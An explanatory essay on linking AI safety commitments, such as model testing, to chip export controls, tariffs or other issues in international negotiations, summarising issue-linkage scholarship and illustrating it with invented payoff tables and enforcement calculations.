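# Whether AI safety commitments should be linked to other issues in international negotiations

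## What it means to link AI safety to other issues

A government that wants another government to promise to test its most capable AI systems, or to hold back dangerous ones, has to decide what to offer in return. It can make the same promise, or offer something closely related, such as access to the specialised chips on which AI systems run. It can also offer a concession on an unrelated issue, such as a tariff cut or a softer position in a territorial dispute. Diplomats have struck bargains of all these kinds over textiles, weapons and the sea floor, and political scientists have argued since the 1970s about when such bargains make sense.

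An AI safety commitment is a state's promise to test, secure, restrict or report on AI systems to reduce severe risks. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) lists the risks that usually come up: AI systems that act on their own against their makers' wishes, AI that helps weapons spread, and failures of critical infrastructure.

### Why a state may want something in return

A dangerous AI system can cause harm outside the country that built it, but the country that tests and delays its own systems bears most of the burden of preventing that harm. It loses time and sales, while other countries share the safety benefits. Competition makes this worse. In Winter-Levy's account, the race between the United States and China already gives each side reasons to cut corners, and a race among three or four powers would leave even less room for careful testing.

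Suppose that testing costs each of two states 10, and that each state's testing gives each of them a safety benefit worth 6. A state that tests alone pays 10 and gets 6, so it does not test. If both test, each pays 10 and gets 12, so they can agree to trade testing for testing without bringing in a second issue.

Suppose instead that the governments see the danger differently. The worried state values each state's testing at 8, and the sceptical state values it at 3. Under the same swap, the worried state comes out 6 ahead (16 less 10) and the sceptical state 4 behind (6 less 10), so the sceptical state declines. But if the worried state also hands over something worth 5, both come out ahead by 1. This is a side payment, something of value given to a party to make up for what it loses by agreeing. Most of the dispute over linkage is about where the side payment should come from.

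### Linkage, packages and ringfencing

Issue linkage means making a settlement on one issue depend on a settlement, or on behaviour, in another. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, described it as a single state making its conduct on one issue contingent on what another state does in a different area.

Between 1969 and 1972, the Nixon administration wanted Japan to limit its textile exports to the United States. *Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave, 2010) attributes its eventual success to linking textiles with Okinawa, the Japanese prefecture that the United States then occupied and that Japan wanted back. Textiles from Taiwan threatened the same American industry, and Washington had similar leverage there. Yet Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger refused to connect trade with security in Taiwan's case, and resisted officials and outsiders who wanted them to. The issues were much the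 same in both cases, so the difference came from the White House's choice about whether to link them.

A package deal is one agreement that settles several issues together, so that no party can accept only the parts it likes. Packages often include side payments. *Why Collaborate?* (Haas, 1980), a much-cited article on linkage, discusses how negotiators might interlock separate economic deals so that countries that saw only costs in a large package, especially the poorest, would gain something from it.

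The opposite of linkage is ringfencing, which means keeping each issue in its own agreement so that failure in one leaves the others in force. In *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage*, Drezner (2026) writes that most American administrations since the Second World War treated many subjects as separate bargains, each with its own institutions and norms. He thinks this is the right approach where those institutions and norms seem to work. But a state that ringfences an issue gives up leverage. According to Leebron (2002), in *Linkages*, the United States opposed China's entry into the world trading system for years partly because Chinese membership would stop Washington from linking trade to human rights and Taiwan.

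A matched incentive is a reward or penalty from the same activity that the commitment governs. It falls between a straight swap and a package of widely different issues. The standard example is access to AI chips in return for keeping those chips secure.

### Chips, compute and export controls

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Developers train an advanced AI model by running huge amounts of data through thousands of these chips, and they need more chips afterwards to answer users' queries, a stage called inference. The computing power the chips supply is called compute. It matters to negotiators because it limits what a country can build, and because a government can count chips and stop them at a port, which is much harder to do with ideas or files. Export controls are rules that forbid the sale of listed goods to other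 countries or require a licence for it. Winter-Levy reported that, as of December 2024, American firms designed and owned the largest share of the world's high-end GPUs, and the US government had extended its export controls on top-end chips beyond China to other countries, some of them in the Middle East. He describes a school of thought that would use this position to bargain, selling AI technology in exchange for political and technological concessions, including safety and security standards. He also warns that the position may not last.

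### Tactical and substantive linkage

Haas's article popularised a distinction between two reasons for linking issues. Tactical linkage joins unrelated issues solely for bargaining leverage. Substantive linkage joins issues that affect each other, so that settling one would work badly without settling the other. The link between Okinawa and textiles was tactical. Linking a rule on the safety of AI models to a rule on their theft would be substantive, because a thief can strip out the safeguards that the developer built in.

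Betts and Musgrave interpret Haas's idea of a substantive link differently. In *Conceptualising Interconnections in Global Governance*, Betts (2006) explains that Haas based such links on "consensual knowledge", meaning generally accepted beliefs about cause and effect. On this reading, facts affect the bargaining only once the negotiators believe them. Musgrave takes Haas to require some intrinsic connection between the issues. Haas's own notes support Betts's reading, because in them he rejects the idea of "objectively real" issue-areas and says he wants to describe only what the actors can experience.

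People who look at the same package of issues often disagree about whether its parts belong together. Haas judged the Law of the Sea negotiations of the 1970s, which covered deep-sea mining and much else, to be a premature package of concerns with little in common except that they involved the sea. A blog post, *Issue linkage in the Law of the Sea* (2011), quotes that judgement and calls it "really wrong". Haas also relied heavily on Robert Rothstein's work on a United Nations plan to stabilise commodity prices, while conceding that Rothstein saw the plan's linkages as essentially tactical, a way to hold a mixed coalition of developing countries together. AI negotiators should expect the same disagreement, with one government saying that chips and model safety are obviously a single subject and another seeing the link as a pretext.

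Betts thinks it matters whether linked issues are really related, because a side payment persuades only if the parties can see some relationship between the issues. Existing institutions and ideas limit which relationships they can see. Okinawa is an awkward case for this view, since textiles have no bearing on who governs an island. Musgrave's explanation is that the United States was so much stronger than its allies that it could give them something close to an ultimatum. That may explain Okinawa, but it gives less reason to expect unrelated leverage to work on a rival of comparable strength.

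### Promises and threats

A link can involve a promise ("we will lift this restriction if you test") or a threat ("we will impose it if you don't"). Stein distinguished mutual linkage, which helps both states avoid an outcome that each likes less than some available alternative, from coerced and threat-induced linkage, where one side applies pressure to the other. He added that a threat's credibility depends partly on whether the state can undo it after carrying it out. A government can restore a suspended chip licence, but chips it has already shipped are hard to recall.

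The political scientist Kenneth Oye, as Leebron explains, drew a related distinction between exchange and extortion. In Oye's formal sense, a state engages in extortion when it withholds cooperation that would benefit it whatever the other side did on the linked issue. For example, a government would be engaging in extortion if it wanted a hotline for AI accidents for its own protection but refused to set one up until the other side cut tariffs.

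Leebron points out that the line between a threat and a promise depends on the status quo and on what each party prefers. For example, an offer to ease chip controls is a promise if the starting point is a world with the controls in place. If the starting point is the open trade that came before, the controls themselves were the threat, and easing them only ends a punishment. The United States has strong reason to adopt the first starting point, and China the second.

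### A scale of relatedness

Dividing AI bargains into just "linked" and "not linked" would hide most of the important differences between them. The table below runs from the closest match to the loosest. In the table, "model safety" means testing AI models for dangerous abilities and restricting those that fail.

| What one state offers | What it wants from the other | How the two relate |
|---|---|---|
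| Testing of its own models | Testing of the other's models | The same activity on both sides, with no second issue |
| Access to chips | Security for those chips, against theft or resale | The same goods: a matched incentive |
| Access to chips | Model safety | Different activities, but the chips train and run the models |
| Tariff cuts | Model safety | Little connection beyond the wider economic relationship |
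| Concessions on Taiwan | Model safety | Almost none: a territorial and military dispute |

The steps between the rows are uneven, and even the rows at either end are not clear-cut cases. An exchange of testing for testing can involve more than one issue, for example when one state's tests cover cyberattacks and the other's cover politically unwelcome speech. Taiwan, which seems unrelated to model safety, is connected to it because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's most advanced chips.

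Musgrave describes issues as closer together or further apart. Trade, environmental protection and arms control have few connections with one another, partly because of their nature but more, he suspects, because different offices handle them. Nuclear warheads on submarines, on land and on bombers are also formally distinct issues, but they are so closely related that a negotiator can give a little on one and take a little on another. Once issues are completely interchangeable, only one issue is left. On this view, reorganising a ministry could bring the issues in an AI bargain closer together or move them further apart without any change in the technology.

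Exchanging chip access for model safety falls in the middle of the scale. Under this proposal, which analysts debate as "chips for safety", the United States would ease its export controls and China would make AI safety commitments. The linkage is substantive because the two issues are connected, but that doesn't necessarily make it helpful. The chips would also increase China's capacity to build the systems that its commitments are meant to restrain, whereas a tariff cut would have no such direct effect. Closeness on the scale therefore doesn't show whether a reward is wise.

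### Linked terms and shared meetings

Two issues are linked when the settlement of one depends on the settlement of the other. Presidents who spend a morning on tariffs and an afternoon on AI may still settle each on its own merits. If both governments would keep the AI promise even if the tariff deal collapsed, the two issues are not linked.

The American-Chinese summit of May 2026 illustrates the difference between discussing an issue and linking it to others. President Trump told reporters that he had discussed a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan with President Xi, which alone would have made the package only an agenda item. It became linked when Trump called it a "negotiating chip" in a television interview and said that his decision on it depended on China. Drezner classes this as tactical linkage. Trump did not specify what he wanted in return, though he had been pressing Beijing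 to buy American aircraft and farm goods.

Issues can also be linked even when separate groups negotiate them. In the Uruguay Round, the trade negotiations that created the World Trade Organization in the 1990s, governments assigned trade in services to a formally separate negotiating group. Leebron observes that without linkage, many countries in the existing agreement on goods would have stayed out of the services agreement.

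Cooperation on AI safety can depend on another issue even when no agreement links the two. Winter-Levy reports that some people who favour wide export of American AI worry about losing the cooperation of countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates, which had tentatively joined American-backed efforts on AI safety by late 2024. They fear these countries would stop cooperating if Washington cut their access to models and compute. Nobody had written such a condition into an agreement, but if this prediction is right, those governments' cooperation on safety already depended on American export policy.

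## How a package can produce an agreement that separate talks cannot

A side payment can be a concession on a second issue, and the giver may value that concession much less than the receiver does. Tollison and Willett (1979) used this idea to argue for linkage in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. They saw most of the well-known linkages of their day as power plays, in which a country dominant on one issue tried to use its leverage on others. Their own argument drew on the economics of exchange, in which two people trade because each wants what the other has more than what he gives up. States that link issues for the same reason can reach more agreements that benefit each side.

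### Trading across unequal priorities

In a hypothetical negotiation, a leading state controls the best chips and worries about dangerous AI, while a follower wants the chips and worries less. Diplomats have two proposals. Under one, the follower tests its most capable models for dangerous abilities. Under the other, the leading state lets the follower buy advanced chips. The values below are invented, and zero represents no deal.

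| Proposal | Leading state | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | +4 | −2 |
| Chip access | −2 | +5 |
| Both together | +2 | +3 |

If the two states negotiate over testing alone, the follower refuses, because it would lose 2. If they negotiate over chips alone, the leading state refuses for the same reason. More patient diplomacy won't help as long as these values hold, since each separate deal leaves one state worse off than no deal. If one agreement covers both issues, the leading state gives up 2 to gain 4 and the follower gives up 2 to gain 5, so both sign.

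Each government adds up its own column and checks whether the total is above zero, so nobody has to compare the leading state's 4 with the follower's 5. The deals that pass this check for every party make up the "zone of possible agreement." Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, pointed out that negotiators often choose which issues to negotiate, and that adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone. In the example, no proposal passes for every party by itself, but the combined package does.

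### What the trade requires

The trade depends on the two states having different priorities, which McKibben (2008), in *The Effects of Issue Linkage on State Bargaining Strategies*, calls an offsetting distributional pattern. In the example, the follower has to value chip access at more than 2, and the leading state has to lose less than 4 by granting it. If the leading state's security officials put that loss at 5, the package leaves their country with a net loss of 1, and the deal fails.

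The argument also requires that the values can be added together. *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) explicitly assumes that the payoff from a linked agreement equals the sum of the payoffs from two separate ones. That is reasonable for textiles and an island, but doubtful for chips and model safety, because they affect each other. The leading state's total may therefore be lower than 2, and the table can't show by how much.

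Each side must also be able to deliver its half of the deal. If the leading state ships the chips and the follower then skips the tests, the leading state ends up at −2 and the follower at +5. A leading state that expects this won't sign. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) gives an example from the Obama administration's attempt to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay. American officials asked the president of Yemen to start a rehabilitation programme for the Yemeni detainees, who made up about half of the remaining prisoners, and he asked how many dollars the United States would bring. Each side had something the other wanted, but the exchange failed because Yemen could not promise to hold the men for more than a few weeks.

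Finally, chips have to win the follower over at a smaller loss to the leading state than anything else it could offer. Cash is no better in this example, since the leading state would have to pay more than 2 to cover the follower's loss from testing, and it loses exactly 2 by selling the chips. But suppose the leading state could help the follower build testing laboratories, at a loss of 1 to itself and a gain of 3 to the follower. Testing plus laboratories gives the leading state +3 and the follower +1, so both still gain, and the leading state does better than it would by selling chips. The follower would prefer the chips and may hold out for them. The leading state should therefore compare the chip deal with the other things it could offer, as well as with no deal.

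Negotiating also uses up some of the gain. Carraro and Marchiori credit Tollison and Willett's article and Sebenius's with stressing that linkage raises transaction costs, meaning the time, staff and information that a negotiation requires. If a combined negotiation reduces each government's payoff by 2 more than separate talks would, it erases the leading state's entire gain.

### How an added issue can sink a deal

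Adding an issue can also shrink the zone of possible agreement or destroy it, as Sebenius emphasised. Suppose the follower insists on including a territorial concession that is worth +1 to it and −3 to the leading state. The package is now worth −1 to the leading state and +4 to the follower. The leading state rejects it, so the two states don't agree on testing or chip access either. Dropping the territorial demand would make the deal possible again.

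Adding an issue can endanger a deal even when both governments like the addition. Suppose they add a tariff cut worth +1 to each, which raises the totals to +3 and +4. The leading state's legislature has to approve the package, and some of its members represent districts whose factories compete with the newly cheap imports. These members had no opinion about AI testing, but now they have a reason to vote against the package. If the vote is close, they can defeat an agreement that is better for both governments than the one it replaced. A single number for each state doesn't show who inside the state can block the deal. Similarly, officials and legislators who would have let an AI testing agreement through may fight one that also loosens export controls on chips.

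When many countries negotiate, a package can lose members as well as gain them. In Carraro and Marchiori's model, countries decide whether to link an environmental agreement, whose benefits reach everyone, to an agreement on technological cooperation, whose benefits go mainly to its members. Linking the two may bring more countries into the environmental agreement, but it may also drive some out of the technology agreement, because a country that wants only the technology must join both or neither. The model assumes that countries must agree unanimously to link, and that each agrees only if its worst result with linkage beats its best result without. Real governments are often less careful than this very cautious rule assumes, but it shows why countries may decline to link even when linking would increase the number of signatories. Carraro and Marchiori also cite a finding by Alberto Alesina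 and colleagues that a coalition covering too many issues may attract only a few countries.

### Recruiting supporters at home

New issues also bring in new supporters, and the political scientist Christina Davis has studied when these outweigh the opponents. She chose farm trade because it is a hard case. Farmers in Japan and Europe were well organised and stood to lose heavily from imports, while the consumers who would have gained from cheaper food barely organised. A car manufacturer has no reason to take on the farm lobby in talks about beef alone, but it has one if its own access to foreign markets depends on a deal that includes beef. In *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, Davis (2001) argues that a package works by giving exporters this reason to lobby, so that politicians can accept a deal in which some of their constituents lose.

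This works only if the exporters believe that the issues are tied together. The Tokyo Round of world trade talks in the 1970s covered farming and industry, but it ended in ten agreements, and governments could choose which ones to join. In *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's later book, Schoppa describes farming as a side issue in that round. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, was supposed to be all or nothing from the start. Latin American governments made that believable in 1990 by walking out of a meeting in Brussels and refusing to negotiate on anything without a substantial farm deal. In 1991 Arthur Dunkel, the head of the world trade body, put every part of the negotiation into one draft. Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, endorsed the draft at once and urged the government to be more flexible on farming. In 1993 Japan ended its ban on rice imports. At a 1998 meeting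 of Asia-Pacific governments, by contrast, members could accept or decline each item. Japan refused even a small concession on fish, and its business lobby stayed mostly silent.

Davis also tested the idea statistically on 267 cases of American negotiations with Japan and Europe between 1970 and 1999. She scored each one from 0 to 3 for how firmly it tied farming to other sectors, and classed the outcome as no, minor or major liberalisation. For Japan, with other factors held constant, moving from no link to a strong link raised the predicted chance of major liberalisation by about 70 percentage points, give or take 11. Moving from no American threat to the strongest kind raised it by 38 points. The effect of threats also depended on the ruling party's share of seats in the lower house. Under a specific threat, the chance of major liberalisation was 15 per cent when the party held 40 per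 cent of the seats, and 74 per cent when it held 60 per cent. She found no such dependence for linkage. She attributes this to linkage making a concession politically easier, whereas a threat makes it harder. The published version, *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (Davis, 2004), reports that firmly linked talks encouraged farm liberalisation in both Japan and Europe.

The margin of 11 points probably makes these impressive figures look more certain than they are. Davis counted each commodity as a separate case, so the Uruguay Round alone supplies about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones, including many of those with the strongest link. Anything else that was unusual about that negotiation would look like an effect of linkage. The package was also not the only reason the deal succeeded. The exporters' support made it possible, but the Japanese government also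 paid for a $6 billion programme for rural areas, as a side payment to farmers, when it ratified the farm agreement.

Lee argues in *Organizing for Issue Linkage* that linkage widens domestic support only when the groups it is meant to attract can enforce it. Their ability to do so depends on whether they can rely on international organisations to gather information about compliance and to mobilise when enforcement fails. She tested this on American environmental groups, which earlier theories would expect to back trade deals with environmental terms.

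In the chips-and-testing example, the follower's AI companies want the chips, so they have a reason to press their government to accept testing, much as Keidanren pressed Tokyo on farming. The leading state's chip makers would also lobby for the package because it lets them sell, but they would be just as happy to sell without any testing. If they persuade their government to lift the controls separately, the follower's companies get the chips anyway and no longer have a reason to argue for testing. The domestic route therefore works only if the leading state can keep the two issues linked despite pressure from its own exporters.

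### The record of alliance negotiations

Studying only successful treaties makes it hard to tell whether linkage helps, because failed negotiations are left out. Paul Poast therefore searched published diplomatic histories for failed talks on military alliances and added them to an existing database of alliances that states had formed. The combined set, described in his 2013 article, contains 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European power, of which 181 ended in agreement and 127 did not. In one of the failures, in 1816, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain would help only if Spain opened those colonies to trade, and Spain refused.

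Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, analysed the negotiations from 1860 onwards to estimate how an offer of trade cooperation affected the chance of agreement. He used matching, which pairs each negotiation that included an offer with a similar one that did not, and then compares how often each group reached agreement. Without matching, the comparison would mislead if, for example, states made offers mainly in small negotiations between neighbours, which might have succeeded anyway. For the earlier period, the traits he matched on included the size of the smallest army involved, the number of states, whether they shared borders and whether a major crisis was under way.

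For 1860 to 1945, the offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points, a figure that also appears in Poast's dissertation, *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*. This estimate may be too high, because historians may not have recorded every trade offer that failed. When Poast allowed for this, the largest effect consistent with the data was 23 points, which is still substantial and safer to cite.

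In a 2013 article, Poast then ran the same kind of test on 1815 to 1859 and got the opposite result: a trade offer lowered the chance of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he warns that the sample is very small. He attributes the result to governments not yet valuing trade deals much. Britain and France signed the first major free-trade treaty between European powers only in 1860, and before then British enthusiasm for free trade made other countries suspicious. Richard Cobden, the British free-trade campaigner, recalled that efforts to persuade foreigners had only helped the protectionists among them. This fits how packages work, because a concession can't make up for a government's loss if that government doesn't value it. Negotiators of AI safety commitments should therefore check that the other government still wants what they are offering.

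Both estimates rest on very few offers. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included any economic offer, and only 12 of those offers concerned trade, split between the two periods. Poast also cites other scholars' objection that states may add issues only when they are already likely to agree. Matching can remove the effect of traits that a researcher has recorded, such as army size, but not the effect of an eagerness to agree that the histories don't record.

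Poast (2013), in *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, also examined whether linked agreements held up better. The study looked at buffer states, which lie between two rivals and have trouble finding allies who will stand by them. Buffer states whose alliances contained trade provisions suffered fewer opportunistic violations by their partners and fewer attacks by outsiders than buffer states in other alliances, and they avoided invasion and occupation more often. Why a trade clause might make a partner keep its word is a question about enforcement across issues, separate from how states come to sign.

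### From allies to rivals

Poast argues that his findings should apply widely. Few negotiations have higher stakes than those over military alliances, so if linkage works there, it should work for "a whole host of negotiations". This is only partly convincing for AI talks between rivals, because hostility makes agreement difficult in a different way than high stakes do. States discussing an alliance usually fear the same enemy. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XII-7* (2021), a set of reviews of Poast's later book, the states in the failed talks wanted an alliance but could not agree on its terms. A trade offer only had to close the remaining gap. In the chips example, however, the follower doesn't want the testing agreement at all until it is offered something in return.

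The concessions also differ in their effects. Trade that makes an ally richer strengthens the alliance, so the state offering it may gain twice, whereas advanced chips strengthen a rival, which is a disadvantage for the state offering them. The alliance record therefore supports the general claim that a valued concession can turn a refusal into an agreement, but it gives little guidance on how often this would happen between the United States and China. Neither the 36-point nor the 23-point figure should be applied to that case.

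Rivals also have more reason to hide how much they care about each issue. A package may help here. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) analyses a bargaining model in which states can say anything without penalty. With one issue on the table, talk conveys no information. With two or more, states can sometimes show through talk alone which issue matters more to them. A follower that says it cares most about chips also admits that it cares less about avoiding tests, so the leading state learns something from the statement.

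But an offer also reveals information about the state that makes it. Poast cites a warning by James Morrow, who studied bargaining in crises, that the other side may take an offer of linkage as a sign of weakness. In the example, the leading state gains 2 from the deal. If its offer of chips reveals how badly it wants the tests, the follower can demand a further concession that reduces that gain by up to 2, and the leading state would still do better to accept than to walk away.

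## How linkage affects compliance and the survival of an agreement

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI, so each will keep its promise only while it gains more by doing so than by breaking it. Linking the promise to a second agreement gives each government more to lose by cheating. But a government that openly changes its mind about AI may then have to give up the second agreement too, even if that agreement is working well.

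### When an agreement enforces itself

The gain from cheating usually comes before the loss. A state that secretly trains a forbidden model gains a head start this year. When its partner finds out, the partner stops cooperating too, and the cheating state loses the benefits of cooperation from then on. An agreement is self-enforcing if the one-time gain from cheating is no greater than the present value of those lost benefits.

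Economists work out that value with a discount factor, δ, which is what a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth now. A loss of L in every later period is worth L(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) today, which adds up to Lδ/(1 − δ). If T is the gain from cheating, the agreement holds when

T ≤ Lδ/(1 − δ).

In *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, Limão (2002) calculates the discount factor by multiplying a government's patience by the probability that the relationship lasts another period. A patient government that expects relations to collapse therefore has a low discount factor.

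Suppose δ is 0.6, so that losing 1 in every later period costs 1.5 today. The other values in the table are invented.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Loss per period | Loss in today's value | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Trade alone | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | Yes |
| AI and trade linked | 6 | 5 | 7.5 | Yes |

When the agreements are linked, each government responds to a violation of either one by ending both. As Limão explains, a government that expects punishment on both issues will cheat on both if it cheats at all. Its gain from cheating is therefore 5 plus 1, or 6. This is less than the 7.5 it would lose if both agreements ended, so both hold.

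The trade agreement had 3.5 more deterrence than it needed, and the AI agreement had 2 too little. In a 1996 working paper, *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo described using a surplus in one agreement to cover a shortfall in another, which he called "reallocating slack enforcement power" between separable issues. Limão traces the logic to work by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston on companies that compete in several markets. If these companies can barely sustain a price-fixing deal in one market, they can support it by threatening a price war in another. Poast's finding that buffer states' allies broke their word less often when the alliance included trade terms is at least consistent with this.

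World trade law already allows some punishment across issues. Limão cites Ecuador, which won permission to ignore its intellectual property obligations to the European Union in retaliation for the EU's rules on banana imports.

Linking does not rescue every weak agreement. With these values, the AI agreement alone needs a discount factor of at least 0.71, the trade agreement alone needs 0.25, and the linked pair needs about 0.55. If the discount factor drops to 0.5, a government in the linked pair faces a loss of only 5 against a temptation of 6, so it would break both agreements. The trade agreement alone would still have held, with a loss of 3 against a temptation of 1, so the governments would have done better to keep it separate.

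### Moving enforcement and adding to it

In the example, negotiators give nothing up by using the spare deterrence for AI, because the trade terms are fixed. Real negotiators can use it for trade, by cutting tariffs until the temptation to cheat is as large as the threatened loss can deter. If they have already done so, no deterrence is left over for AI. Limão shows that when governments value the two issues independently, linkage then strengthens cooperation on one issue but weakens it on the other. An environmental agreement could become stricter, but tariffs would have to rise. He cites a laboratory experiment by Owen Phillips and Charles Mason in which cooperation likewise rose in one market and fell in the other when the players met in both.

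According to Spagnolo's paper, linkage also increases total deterrence when the issues are substitutes and reduces it when they are complements. Issues are substitutes when success on one matters less to a government that is already succeeding on the other. Cheating on both then brings less than the sum of the two separate gains, while losing both agreements hurts more than the sum of the two separate losses. Issues are complements when a gain on one makes a gain on the other more valuable. If cheating on AI and trade together brought 8 instead of 6, the linked agreement in the example would fail, because the threatened loss is at most 7.5.

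Limão's favourable case for linkage is much like Spagnolo's, although he describes it as one of complements and so appears to reach the opposite result. His term refers to policy instruments, a tariff and a pollution tax, and governments cooperate by lowering the tariff and raising the tax. When these instruments are complements, more cooperation on tariffs makes further cooperation on pollution less valuable. Linkage adds deterrence in Limão's model only if the pollution crosses borders, governments care about it a great deal, and lobbies for import-competing industries are not too powerful. AI risks meet the cross-border condition. A government that thinks those risks are exaggerated would not care enough to meet the second condition, and such a government is the one that others most want to bind.

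Although chips and AI are closely connected, linking commitments on chips and model safety could either weaken or strengthen compliance. A state may gain more from diverting chips and skipping safety tests together than from the two violations separately, which would make the issues complements and weaken the link's deterrent effect. On the other hand, losing access to chips hurts most when the safety agreement has collapsed and everyone is racing, which makes a joint punishment heavier.

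When issues are complements, Spagnolo suggests that governments may do better to hand them to separate, independent national agencies. An agency whose aims differ from the government's can make a threat more believable, since it may be willing to carry out a punishment that the government would rather waive. He gives central banks as an example in a later revision, *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation*. A chip-licensing office with a narrow security mandate might play this role if presidents couldn't overrule it during tariff talks.

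### When an agreement turns bad after signing

The enforcement condition assumes that the benefits of cooperation are known and constant. Long, Richardson and Stähler drop that assumption in *Issue linkage versus ringfencing in international agreements* (2023). In their model, governments sign before they know what an agreement will be worth to them, and each can leave once it finds out. They conclude that ringfencing beats linkage if the uncertainty is large enough, even when the issues do not affect each other.

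Suppose a state gains 4 from trade but has just begun to lose 3 from the AI agreement, perhaps because a new training method has made the agreement's limits far more burdensome. If the two agreements are separate, the state leaves the AI agreement and keeps trade. If they are linked, it must keep both or drop both. Keeping both still gives it a net gain of 1, so it stays, and the link preserves the AI agreement for its partner.

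If the burden is 10, staying in both agreements makes the state 6 worse off overall, so it leaves both. If the agreements had been ringfenced, the state would still have left the AI agreement but stayed in the trade one. Linkage therefore protects the AI agreement when it turns out moderately worse for the state than expected, but when it turns out much worse, the trade agreement is lost as well.

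These figures describe one state after receiving the bad news. To choose the better design, governments have to weigh all the possible outcomes before they sign. The simplest version of the model in *Issue linkage versus Ringfencing in Trade Agreements* (2019) assumes two identical countries. Each agreement turns out well or badly for each country, independently of everything else, and only that country observes the outcome. If either country leaves an agreement, both get zero from it. The model also assumes that each agreement is worth having on average and that one country's good outcome outweighs the other's bad one.

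To complete the example, suppose trade is worth 4 if it turns out well and −1 if it turns out badly, the AI agreement is worth 12 if it turns out well, and every outcome has a one-in-two chance. A good AI outcome has to be worth more than 10 for the severe case to meet the paper's assumptions.

| Value of a bad AI outcome | Expected value per country if linked | Expected value per country if separate |
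|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5.25 | 4 |
| −10 | about 3.4 | 4 |

A separate agreement survives only if it turns out well for both countries, which happens one time in four. Each country can therefore expect a quarter of 4 plus a quarter of 12 from two separate agreements, or 4 in total. If a bad AI outcome is worth −3, a country stays in the linked deal unless both of its own outcomes are bad. The deal is then worth 16 to it if both turn out well, 11 if only AI does, and 1 if only the other issue does. Each case has a one-in-four chance, so together they contribute 7. The deal survives only if the partner also stays, which happens three times in four, so the expected value is 5.25. If a bad AI outcome is worth −10, a country stays only if AI turns out well, and the same calculation gives about 3.4.

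Long and colleagues show that linkage is better than ringfencing only if a good outcome on either issue outweighs a bad one on the other and the possible losses are small enough compared with the possible gains. In a version of the model with a continuous range of equally likely outcomes, ringfencing is better once the worst possible loss exceeds about 2.07 times the average gain. Nobody knows what that ratio would be for an AI agreement. The range of outcomes is probably much wider than for an ordinary tariff agreement, because a limit on training could prevent a catastrophe or, if a country outside the agreement took the lead, could look like a serious strategic mistake.

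The model also conflicts with Spagnolo's. If cheating is the main danger, a weak agreement should be paired with a strong one, because the strong one has more deterrence than it needs. But Long and colleagues find that linkage works best when the two agreements are about equally likely to succeed, because tying a likely success to a doubtful one puts the likely success at risk too often. A stable trade relationship would therefore be a good partner for an AI agreement that governments are tempted to violate, but a poor one for an AI agreement that they may soon regret.

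Part of the uncertainty is political. *The scope of international agreements* (Vaaßen 2022), a dissertation on the model, explains that voters may reject a policy that benefits their country, and that politicians respond to voters. Only politicians at home can judge the public mood well. Because outsiders can't judge this well, a government could pretend that the AI part had become intolerable to get better terms, so the model rules out renegotiation. In practice, diplomats do sometimes let a partner drop one part of a package. But if everyone expected them to, the link would stop deterring anyone and the package would work like separate agreements.

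All these comparisons count only the two governments' gains and losses, but an AI agreement may also protect people in other countries. Someone who thinks governments underestimate AI risk could therefore favour a link that keeps a reluctant state in the agreement, even where ringfencing scores higher in the model. The argument is much weaker at −10, where the reluctant state leaves anyway.

### Shocks that hit several countries

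Long and colleagues assume that bad news reaches each country separately. *Take one or more at a time?* (Stähler and Vaaßen, 2025) allows for common shocks and finds that they make ringfencing relatively more attractive.

In the earlier example, if the AI agreement becomes a burden of 3 for one country but stays valuable for the other, the link preserves something worth having. If it becomes a burden of 3 for both, the link preserves an agreement that neither government wants. Each country gets 1 from the linked deal, whereas with separate agreements they could abandon the AI agreement and keep trade worth 4 to each.

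Many changes in AI would be common shocks. A discovery that let developers build dangerous systems with few chips, or rapid progress in a country that had not signed, would weaken a limit on compute for every signatory. Other shocks would affect the parties differently, such as a breakthrough that gave one of them a large lead. Common shocks can also make restraint more attractive. After a serious AI accident, governments might stay in the agreement without any link to other issues. The finding weighs against linkage mainly where governments expect restraint to become less attractive to all of them at once.

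### Compulsory packages with three or more countries

When an agreement has several members, one may leave while the others continue to cooperate. In *Issue linkage and issue tie-in in multilateral negotiations*, Conconi and Perroni (2002) distinguish the freedom to combine issues from a compulsory tie-in, a rule that countries must cooperate on both issues or neither. They model three identical countries that trade with one another and are affected by the same pollution, and examine whether full cooperation on trade and pollution would last. The model assumes that agreements are binding on those who sign them, so it covers participation but not cheating.

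When trade matters a great deal, linking an environmental agreement to a trade agreement can help keep countries in the environmental one. In one of the paper's examples, each of three countries gets a payoff of 0.722 from full cooperation. A country that left only the environmental agreement would get 0.742, because the other two would go on cutting pollution. Linking the agreements would force it to leave both, which would give it only 0.642, so it stays.

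When trade matters little, the same rule can give a country a reason to leave. In another example, each of three countries gets 0.907 under full cooperation. A country that leaves both agreements gets 0.923 if the other two keep cutting pollution. Without a tie-in, those two would do slightly better by ending their environmental agreement and keeping their trade agreement. That would reduce the deserter's payoff to 0.859, so a country that foresees this stays. With the tie-in, the remaining pair can't end one agreement without losing the other, so they keep both and the deserter gains.

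Conconi and Perroni also tried 190 combinations of values for two of the model's parameters. Linkage made a difference in 37 per cent of them, and it helped in nine-tenths of those cases. This supports linkage, but the proportions depend on the range of values they chose, and some results changed when they altered how countries divide the gains. They conclude that linkage suits environmental problems that are small relative to trade, and is more likely to impede cooperation on a problem as large as climate change.

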